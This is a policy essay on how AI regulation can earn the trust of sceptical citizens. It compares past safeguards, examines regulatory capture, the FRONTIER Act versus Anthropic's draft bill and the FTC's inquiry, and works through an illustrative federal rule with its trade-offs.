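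EFSA also attracted suspicion. Critics objected to its experts' links to the food industry, and in 2012 the European Parliament postponed approval of the authority's accounts, partly because of conflicts of interest. EFSA's scientists usually found modified crops as safe as ordinary ones, yet member states rarely reached the majority needed to approve or reject them, so the Commission usually had to decide. Independent scientific advice made it harder for governments to oppose a crop on safety grounds, but it didn't change their minds.

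In 2015 the EU allowed governments to ban the growing of approved genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used the new power. Ministers who disliked the crops no longer had to claim that they were dangerous. Exporters could still object to a ban, but they no longer had to disprove a safety claim first.

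### Comparing the safeguards

| | Encryption | Gun checks | TraceTogether | Modified crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secret cipher | Public rules, but owners can't inspect the databases | Public code, but police access undisclosed | Unannounced freeze, which the EU denied |
| Purpose limitation | Keys only for lawful wiretaps | In statute, with deletion in 24 hours | A promise, then a statute with exceptions | None specific to the freeze |
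| Broken promise | "Independent" key holders were both in the executive | ATF kept some data against the rules | Police could use the data | No formal promise, but undue delay |
| Science separate from policy | No, NIST promoted the chip and held keys | Not an issue | No | Yes, from 2002 |

Secrecy did the most damage when people could easily imagine that the hidden facts were worse than they were. SKIPJACK turned out to be sound, but nobody outside the review could know that. In Singapore and the EU, officials kept quiet about facts that were bound to come out, and the denial or delay became evidence against them. An AI regulator will sometimes have good reason to hide technical details, as in the cryptography dispute of 2026, but it has much less reason to hide who can use its data or whether an unofficial ban exists.

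Some limits on how data could be used were easier to break than others. A minister promised one such limit, but an ordinary police power that he had forgotten overrode it. The American statute stopped the FBI from searching gun records during its largest terrorism investigation, but it didn't stop the ATF from keeping a forbidden copy of other data. Deleting data or storing it locally protects people better, because officials can't misuse records they don't have. People seem to recognise this difference. In the American experiment on tracing apps, storing data on phones made people more willing to download an app, but an expiry date did not.

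Deleting records reduces safety by an amount that depends on the rule. Under the 24-hour limit, the FBI could no longer use those records to recover guns it had mistakenly allowed people to buy. Deleting AI incident reports after a day would defeat their purpose, which is to reveal patterns over years. But an agency might need a cloud company's customer list only until it had checked for a prohibited buyer, and the gun rule would suit that case well.

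A purpose limitation also needs to name the other laws and agencies that could bypass it. California's SB 53 lets state officials pass reports of AI safety incidents to the federal government. A state law can't easily control how a federal agency uses a report it has received, so citizens who distrust the federal government would want the limit to apply before the transfer. Singapore's 2021 law is a useful model because its limits overrode every other statute.

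The broken promise in Singapore is the hardest case to interpret. It didn't reduce sign-ups, but the government had made the contact-tracing app or token a condition of entering shops. Participants in a voluntary AI programme, such as one in which small developers report accidents in return for advice, could simply leave, and a single similar disclosure might be enough to make them do so. The damage might also appear later, when the government asks for cooperation in another crisis, but nobody has measured that.

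Separating science from policy didn't make Europeans accept genetically modified crops, and it was never likely to satisfy people whose objections weren't about safety. Its main benefit was to clarify the disagreement, because once EFSA had published its assessment, a government that still refused a crop had to dispute the science or give another reason. The experiments on pesticide approval suggest that people value independent evidence, but those respondents judged a written description of a procedure, whereas Europeans had seen years of news about EFSA experts' ties to industry.

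## Does it matter who writes, backs and enforces the rule?

Even a careful reader of an AI law can't see which options the drafters rejected or how they expect a vague phrase to work. Knowing who wrote the law, who backs it and who will enforce it helps readers infer this, although in principle a rule's merits don't depend on who wrote it.

### Moral campaigners and the firms that profit

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance that he thought lay behind many lasting regulations. His example was the laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, which gave politicians a reason they could state in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a steady financial interest in keeping the laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate.

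An industry that profits from a rule can also influence its form. In the 1970s, American power stations could have cut their sulphur pollution by burning low-sulphur coal from western states. But after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned. These plants then needed expensive cleaning equipment and had less reason to choose low-sulphur coal, which helped producers of high-sulphur coal in the east. Environmental groups had also backed the requirement.

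The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in June 2023. He cast people who fear an AI disaster as the Baptists, and chief executives who would like protection from start-ups and open models as the bootleggers. He invests in AI start-ups, so he had a financial interest in the argument. The suspicion extends beyond investors and across party lines. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warned readers of the left-leaning New Republic against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

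Almost every safety rule profits somebody, so finding a backer who gains from one proves little. The coal case suggests a better test, under which a rule fails if another version would protect people as well while doing less for the firms that back it. A licence required of every AI developer, however weak its models, would fail.

### Unexpected endorsers

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in a 1985 model that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because a recommendation against the adviser's own bias is strong evidence. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found a similar effect in a 1966 experiment, where a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued that prosecutors should have more power but not when he argued that they should have less.

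The best recent evidence comes from COVID-19 vaccines, which many Republicans distrusted. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans to see an endorsement of vaccination by Republican politicians, an endorsement by Democratic politicians, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic one and 5.7% higher than the neutral group.

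Larsen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on behaviour by spending $100,000 in October 2021 on YouTube advertisements that showed Donald Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine. They randomly chose which counties saw the advertisements. They estimated that the average county in the campaign gave 103 more doses, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, which is roughly one extra dose per dollar.

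These studies mix the effect of trusting the endorser with the effect of seeing someone endorse a thing against their own interest. Trump's endorsement surprised some of his supporters, but it wasn't against his interest because he had claimed credit for the vaccine. Much of its effect probably came from his supporters' trust in him. An AI rule would benefit from both effects if someone a sceptical group already trusts backed it against their own interest. An engineer who builds open models could do this for people who suspect a plot against open models, but a minister could not.

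Endorsements from both parties can also help. Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) asked nearly 13,000 people in seven countries about pandemic policies and varied who had proposed them. People preferred proposals from their own side's politicians to the other side's. Proposals from a coalition of both parties or from non-political experts had more support overall and divided people less. But the respondents had no reason to suspect that the parties shared a hidden interest. Someone who thinks the AI industry has bought both parties would find a bipartisan bill no more reassuring than a partisan one.

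### From the Sacks charge to the FRONTIER Act

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in response to an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. A week later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption is a fair answer to the claim about start-ups, but it doesn't show that the company had no other interest in the law.

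The government's own motives soon came into question. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models under a Pentagon contract. Meanwhile, other officials were expanding agencies' access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with the label. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March 2026.

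In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. The draft therefore had one sponsor who wanted to override state laws and another who wanted safety rules, and the public could see what each was getting.

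On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company switched the models off for everyone, according to its statement in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the administration had given no public explanation. In a separate commentary, Cato (2026) argued that the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. Libertarians seldom ask for new regulation, so their support is better evidence of a real problem than a regulator's would be.

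On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The six sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, but the bill's section on state laws has no end date (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

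### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe its contents. Both bills would let the government stop a model only over an imminent risk of harm on the scale set by SB 53, but they differ in how it could do so:

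| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by an order that takes effect at once | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| When a judge reviews the evidence | After a final order, which can come up to 45 days after the first one | Before any order |
| How much the judge defers to officials | The judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful | Not at all |
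| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke a licence | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Does the same, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Later changes to standards | Commerce reviews its minimum requirements every year | Only Congress can make them |

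In American mines, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. In an ordinary factory, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court to stop the work. The FRONTIER Act follows the mining approach, while Anthropic's draft follows the factory approach.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. No court could examine the evidence until the Secretary issued a final order, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. A Secretary acting in bad faith could therefore switch off a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend the evidence in court, but couldn't repeat the order on the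 same facts.

The bill also places a useful limit on officials, as the June order shows. These emergency orders would be the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. But officials could avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as national security, which the June order cited. Both the emergency power and the limit also apply only to models above the bill's compute threshold, and by Anthropic's count most of its 2026 models fall below it.

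The FRONTIER Act is much stricter about evaluators than Anthropic's draft. To get a licence, an evaluator must prove its independence from the AI industry and report its funding. It loses the licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because each developer would still hire its own evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did.

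Licensing has won support from groups with different politics. King, a research fellow at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date, partly because it doesn't write technical standards into law. Fathom also praised the bill, as expected of a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verifier.

### Anthropic's reply

Safety campaigners attacked the draft immediately. In Yandle's story the Baptists lend the bootleggers respectability, but here the campaigners refused to. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that under the draft the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving the model in use might harm them. Hashim also criticises the draft but thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in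 some areas, such as companies' security and models that escape containment.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company wrote the draft because congressional offices had asked to see its published ideas in legal language. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but said that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials never use the power.

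Cimino also promised to revise the section on preemption, so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He said the harm threshold for blocking a model came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz thinks this misses the main objection. A dangerous model might do permanent damage while lawyers argue, so he wants officials to be able to stop it first and defend the decision afterwards.

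On 7 December Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft is weak evidence of what Amodei wanted. But his explanation will hardly reassure people who worry about corporate influence, since it means a company circulated a possible federal law that its chief executive hadn't read.

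Neither text is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed in September that the House had referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's text is still a draft, which the company has promised to revise.

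### One clause, two authors

Anthropic's proposal that officials must convince a judge before they block a model looked like self-protection, because the company trains the models that officials might want to block. If a civil liberties group had proposed the same clause, most people would probably have seen it as a restraint on government.

This reaction is partly reasonable. A company that fears abuse of power and a company that wants to avoid regulation would both ask for a court review, so the request doesn't show which motive is behind it. A group that trains no models has one fewer reason to ask for one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida that has no model of its own, made the same case as Cimino, warning that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Sceptics would still want to know who funds the institute.

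The author's identity can also mislead people. Anthropic had already lost the use of two models to an unexplained order, so it had as good a reason as any civil liberties group to want a judge involved. The court review clause would restrain officials just as much whoever wrote it, and would protect Anthropic's rivals too. A citizen who fears state power would be worse off if legislators dropped the clause because Anthropic had asked for it.

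One way to tell the two motives apart is to look for provisions that only one kind of author would want. A civil liberties group would ask for a judge, published reasons and a time limit. It would have no obvious reason to let evaluators certify themselves, to stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model, or to make judges weigh only the harm of blocking a model. These provisions make the self-protective reading of Anthropic's draft more plausible, much as the demand for cleaning equipment in every power station pointed to the coal producers.

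A regulated company can make a limit on state power more believable by also accepting a burden on itself. Anthropic could have proposed that a blocking order take effect at once and lapse unless a judge confirmed it within 14 days, the usual maximum for an emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side. The company would bear the harm from a mistaken order for up to two weeks. It could also have published the draft itself and invited critics to amend it. Legislators could help by publishing a record of who proposed each clause, so that citizens wouldn't need a leak to find out.

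### A regulator that also promotes

The choice of enforcer raises similar doubts, especially if the enforcer is also responsible for the industry's success. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s the commission updated a study of reactor accidents and found that the worst case could kill about 45,000 people, far more than it had estimated in 1957. It didn't release the material until 1973. A body that only regulated safety would have had less reason to withhold the finding.

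Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Much of the NRC's staff came from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the split. The split had removed an official reason to favour the industry, but it couldn't immediately change the regulators' habits.

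Japan repeated the mistake by placing its nuclear safety agency in the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It created an independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

Both American AI bills would give the main role to the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote American business. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and license evaluators, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official and could block a model without that official's agreement. Citizens who suspect the government of favouring big companies have the same reason for concern as the AEC's critics. People who fear political punishment can point to the June order, which also came from the Commerce Department.

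There is a practical case for the arrangement. The department already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has run voluntary tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and a new agency would have to compete for the same few experts. Legislators could keep the testers where they are and give a separate body the power to punish or block.

### Boards, courts and speech

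A board with members from both parties could suit a public whose trust depends on who is president. The NRC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) each have five seats, and by law no more than three members of either may belong to the same party. Minority members can read the files, vote against a decision and publish their reasons. Their silence would also be some evidence that no abuse had occurred, since they would gain from exposing one.

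A bipartisan board works only if the president can't remove its members at will. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, and in June he dismissed a Democratic commissioner from the NRC. Boards are also slow. The Three Mile Island inquiry recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, though President Carter kept the board and gave its chairman more authority in emergencies. A board may therefore be better at licensing evaluators and reviewing past orders than at deciding overnight whether to stop a model.

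People who fear censorship would also want a bar on using safety powers against lawful speech. The FRONTIER Act's list of harms, like SB 53's, doesn't include opinions. But an emergency order could restrict a model's use by particular people or for particular purposes, so an explicit bar would still add some protection.

Officials can get around a legal ban on censorship, as American broadcasting shows. Since 1934 the law has denied the Federal Communications Commission any power of censorship. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said of the broadcasters, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended Kimmel's show that day and brought it back within a week. The commission never issued an order that anyone could challenge. An AI law would need to cover informal pressure too, for example by requiring officials to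 publish any request that a company change what its model tells people.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers almost any company and isn't limited to narrowly defined circumstances. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises a CBS report that the agency also planned to request information from METR, which evaluates both companies' models. Evaluators who expect such requests may become more careful about what they write down, even though the planned request isn't an accusation against METR.

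The investigation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). People who suspect a decoy could welcome the investigation as a sign that the government wasn't relying on the industry's promises. Someone who remembered the "supply chain risk" dispute could instead see it as another way to put pressure on Anthropic.

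On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was presenting its share offering to investors. Anthropic had warned in its filing for the offering that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. Curi does not call the investigation a pretext, and neither does Anthropic in the warning she reports. Unequal scrutiny can have an innocent cause, such as a company reporting more incidents than its rivals, and Anthropic has a financial reason to present an investigation as political.

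A senior agency official responded that the investigation was industry-wide, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A spokesperson told Curi that people at AI companies other than Anthropic had also received demands to testify and that more organisations would receive them later, but gave no details. Citizens can't check this until the agency names the other organisations.

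The FTC had been more open a year earlier, in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots and published the companies' names and the questions. But that was a study, and agencies usually keep investigations of suspected violations confidential, partly to protect companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

Courts can test the FTC's motives when a target sues. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the agency's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised the social network X, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. The FTC appealed. The ruling gives sceptics a reason to look beyond the AI investigation's stated purpose, though it doesn't show that the investigation is retaliatory. They will have better evidence once they can see whether Google, Meta and xAI had to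 answer the same questions as Anthropic, and whether any charges concern the consumer harms the agency cited as its reason for investigating.

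## Can one rule satisfy citizens with opposite suspicions?

A feature that eases one suspicion can strengthen another, so a rule has to address several kinds of distrust at once. The rule below is an invented example for a US federal law. Its figures are round numbers, and it leaves state laws in force.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule covers companies that, with their affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on developing AI in the previous calendar year. |
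| Duty | Before releasing a model, a covered company tests whether it could help cause a disaster: a weapon attack, cyberattack or loss of control that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It publishes the results and reports serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| Audit | Each year a public board picks an auditor for each company at random and pays it from a levy on all of them. The auditor publishes its own report. |
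| Threat model | The regulator publishes how each disaster could happen, the evidence, and the finding that would end the tests. |
| Other uses | Officials may use the rule's powers and information only to prevent these disasters, whatever other laws say. |
| Stopping a release | The regulator can stop a model at once if a disaster is imminent. The order lapses after 14 days unless a judge confirms it. |
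| Expiry | The whole rule ends after four years unless Congress renews it in a separate vote. |
| Amendment | Officials can raise the spending figure. Only Congress can lower it or change anything else. |

### A developer of open models

A developer who publishes small open models and suspects the rule is meant to protect large companies would like the $1 billion spending trigger, because a start-up wouldn't reach it by accident and officials can't lower it later.

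The power to stop a model is more worrying, because many small developers build on open models that large companies release. Under the July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order normally also covers any model made by adjusting the stopped one, and any later model trained largely on its outputs. The order binds outsiders only if they know about it and act together with the original developer, so an independent hobbyist is probably safe. But a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison, and few hobbyists would want to depend on how a court defines acting together.

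It would help to state that an order doesn't bind people who had already downloaded a copy of the model, though this would reduce safety somewhat, since websites could go on hosting it. The developer would also want officials to ask whether a model adds any danger to what is already available. Under the FRONTIER Act, harm from information doesn't count if people can find similar information elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Counting other open models as sources would be fairer to a new developer, but once one dangerous model was released, every later model that was no more dangerous would be exempt.

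### A voter who fears censorship

The rule's list of disasters leaves out opinions, and its ban on other uses stops officials from adding them. But the trigger does little to reassure a voter who fears censorship, because it covers the makers of the most popular chatbots. Officials could pressure those companies by phone, and judges review only formal orders.

This voter would want an explicit speech clause and a public record of officials' requests to change a model's answers. Officials who break the rules won't report themselves, so companies should also have to publish the requests.

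This voter would also care which department holds the power. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. Senator Rand Paul and others accuse that department's cybersecurity agency of pressing social networks to remove posts.

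The accusation has already helped interrupt a safety law. A 2015 act protected companies from lawsuits when they shared warnings about cyberattacks, and it was due to expire after ten years. Paul, who chaired the Senate committee in charge of it, held out for limits on the agency. The act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a few months. The act had little to do with speech, but its expiry date gave a senator who distrusted the agency a chance to block its renewal.

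### A civil-liberties lawyer who fears surveillance

The clause barring other uses matters most to the lawyer, especially because it overrides other laws, which Singapore's first promise about contact-tracing data did not do. The judge also helps, but the narrow trigger doesn't, because a handful of companies hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

Audits and incident reports can expose those conversations. A report on an attempted cyberattack will naturally include the attacker's identity and what they typed. The FRONTIER Act entitles auditors to unredacted records. It restricts incident reports to staff who need to see them but has no general bar on using the reports for other purposes. It also exempts the auditors' assessments from freedom-of-information requests, so the lawyer couldn't use such a request to learn what they contain.

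The lawyer would want reports to leave out names and messages unless officials get a warrant. This would do little harm in a crisis, because American law already lets companies hand over a customer's messages when someone's life is in danger. It would cause more problems in routine work, because one attacker with ten accounts would look like ten people. To prevent this, companies could replace each name with a code that stays the same across reports, though they would have to link the accounts themselves.

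### A voter who thinks the companies wrote it

The audit clause is the best answer to this voter, because companies can't choose or directly pay their auditors. Leaving state laws in force also helps. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from the consumer advocates Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to have the government rather than companies set binding standards, to require independent audits, and to keep letting states go further.

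The illustrative rule meets the last two requests but not the first, because its tests have no pass mark. A company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway, unless the regulator could show that a disaster was imminent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger approach that Senate negotiators have discussed. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block some releases, subject to a challenge in federal court. A pass mark in the statute would frighten the other three citizens less than a broad duty that officials interpret.

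This voter would see several of the other clauses as loopholes. A company could keep its spending just under the limit, lobby officials to raise it, or wait four years. Protecting whistleblowers would help, and the other citizens would have little reason to object. The FRONTIER Act has no channel for whistleblowers, an omission Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

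A second enforcer would help too. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that state attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue. But under the bill's text, a federal lawsuit suspends a state lawsuit over the same violations, so a federal Attorney General who favoured the industry could sue first and settle on lenient terms.

This voter and the developer disagree about state laws. One reason the policy analyst Dean Ball gives for his draft federal statute is that differing state rules hurt start-ups and open-source communities. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The illustrative rule follows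 Haworth's position, and a small developer facing many state laws might resent that.

### Where the clauses conflict

Four years may be too short for the audits. Suppose the board needs the first year to hire staff and write its procedures, and each report appears three months after the year it covers. If Congress starts to decide six months before the rule expires, a rule that lasts T years gives it T − 2 rounds of reports. With five covered companies, that is 10 reports in four years or 25 in seven. If each company seriously broke the rule in one year out of ten, and audits caught every breach, the chance that Congress had seen at least one would be

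1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% after four years, and 1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93% after seven.

Delays would make this worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no market of independent private auditors exists yet, so the government should do the job first. That would be quicker, but the three citizens who fear official power would like it less. A better compromise is to give the clauses different expiry dates. The power to stop a model could expire after three years, since Congress can judge any stop orders as soon as officials issue them. The audits could run for seven.

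The trigger puts developers in direct conflict with voters who blame the companies. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act are meant to satisfy both. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it. A yearly audit is required only for those that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed evaluator must report at least every six months.

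But the bill lets officials only raise these figures, and it makes them consider an increase every two years. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that the compute threshold may need to fall. The illustrative rule also allows only increases. To compensate, the regulator could test the strongest publicly available models from companies outside the rule and publish the results each year. This would give small developers no new duties and would warn Congress if the rule was missing models it should cover.

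Publication can also conflict with safety. If auditors publish a finding that a model gave useful help with a pathogen, attackers learn which model to use. Auditors could hold back such a finding until the company had fixed the fault, but then someone has to stop them from holding back too much. The FRONTIER Act requires a reason for every redaction, and only officials can ask for a review. Citizens who distrust officials would want a cleared expert of their own to have that right, which means letting more people see the dangerous details.

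In an emergency, the 14-day clause doesn't delay the first order, but a judge without technical training may not be able to assess the evidence in time. If the order lapses, a dangerous model becomes available again. The FRONTIER Act leaves court review until later, and its final orders last 90 days, with each renewal requiring a new finding. The speech clause that the anti-censorship voter wants would also slow officials down, since they would probably consult lawyers before acting.

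Much depends on what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a framework under which the government must test each frontier model before release but can't block it, and the developer can go ahead if the testers miss their deadline. People who fear official power would welcome that default, because an agency couldn't stop a release by delaying the test. But the test would depend on the agency having enough staff to finish on time, so people who distrust the companies would expect them to lobby for a smaller agency.

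### Rules that already combine several features

Legislators have combined some of these features, but not all of them:

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Companies describe their use of outside assessors | Yearly audits, plus licensed evaluators for the largest | Federal testing |
| Power to stop a model | None | Temporary emergency orders | No release without testing |
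| Expiry date | None | None | Programme ends after seven years |
| Who can widen the trigger | The legislature | Congress | Congress must approve a new definition |

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the testing programme in the Energy Department. Captain Compliance, a compliance software company, reports in *Congress's AI Evaluation Act* that the programme would have to start within 90 days. The bill reassures people about how long the power lasts and whom it covers, but it would also ban untested models from the market, a stronger power than any in the illustrative rule.

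The FRONTIER Act may still change. According to Targeted News Service, Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow.

No one seems to have tested how people judge an AI rule that combines an expiry date, an audit and a narrow trigger. Lundgren and Tallberg came closest with proposals that combined three features, but they report each feature's average effect across all the combinations, which can't show whether two features reinforce each other. Even proposals with the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale, so a combination that annoys some people may still have broad support. The most popular combination would differ between countries, since Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, Germans preferred international regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

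Gujarat's package of audit reforms is better evidence that features can depend on each other, though that experiment measured honest auditing, not public trust.

Changing several features at once has also won over at least one critic. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but praised the FRONTIER Act for its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases. The praise for narrower preemption is more informative, since an auditing group was likely to welcome more audits anyway.

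### Credibility against protection

Some of the changes that the four citizens want would barely reduce safety. Legislators could protect whistleblowers, publish officials' requests and remove names from reports without weakening the tests. But an early expiry date, a quick lapse of emergency orders and a trigger that can only rise would sometimes deprive an honest regulator of powers it needs. Accepting these limits makes sense if they keep the rule in force long enough to make up for the lost safety.

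Suppose a weaker rule prevents 30% of the harm that would otherwise happen while it is in force, and has a 90% chance of surviving each change of government. A stronger rule prevents 60% but has only a 40% chance. If nobody replaces a repealed rule, the share of all harm that each prevents over n presidential terms is

s × (d₁ + d₂q + d₃q² + ... + dₙqⁿ⁻¹) ÷ (d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ)

where s is the rule's strength, q its chance of surviving and d the danger in each term. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the government changes after every term:

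| Number of terms | Weaker / stronger rule, constant danger | Weaker / stronger rule, danger doubles each term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% / 42% | 28% / 36% |
| 3 | 27% / 31% | 26% / 21% |
| 4 | 26% / 24% | 24% / 12% |

The weaker rule does more good over a long period, and it overtakes the stronger rule sooner if AI becomes more dangerous. Someone who expects the worst danger within a few years should prefer the stronger rule even if the next government will probably repeal it. So people who agree about how a rule works can still disagree about which version to support.

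The record so far gives some support to starting with weak rules. President Biden's order on large training runs lasted less than 15 months. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits and let the state sue over serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment notes that several state bills moved away from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws followed, but it is too early to know whether they will last. SB 53 will face its first change of governor in January 2027.

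Congress may not pass a stronger federal rule soon anyway. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill in the next Congress will need to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which also prefers light regulation, but the veto threat is real. Even bills with some support have stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

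The argument for a weaker rule fails if that rule removes other protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework so far, but judged that its sweeping override of state laws made it "net-negative as written" (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Suppose the weaker rule in the example above overrode state laws that were already preventing 20% of the harm. Its net contribution would be 10%, and it would keep states from passing something better for as long as it lasted. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes, but it still covers most of what the state laws on frontier AI require.
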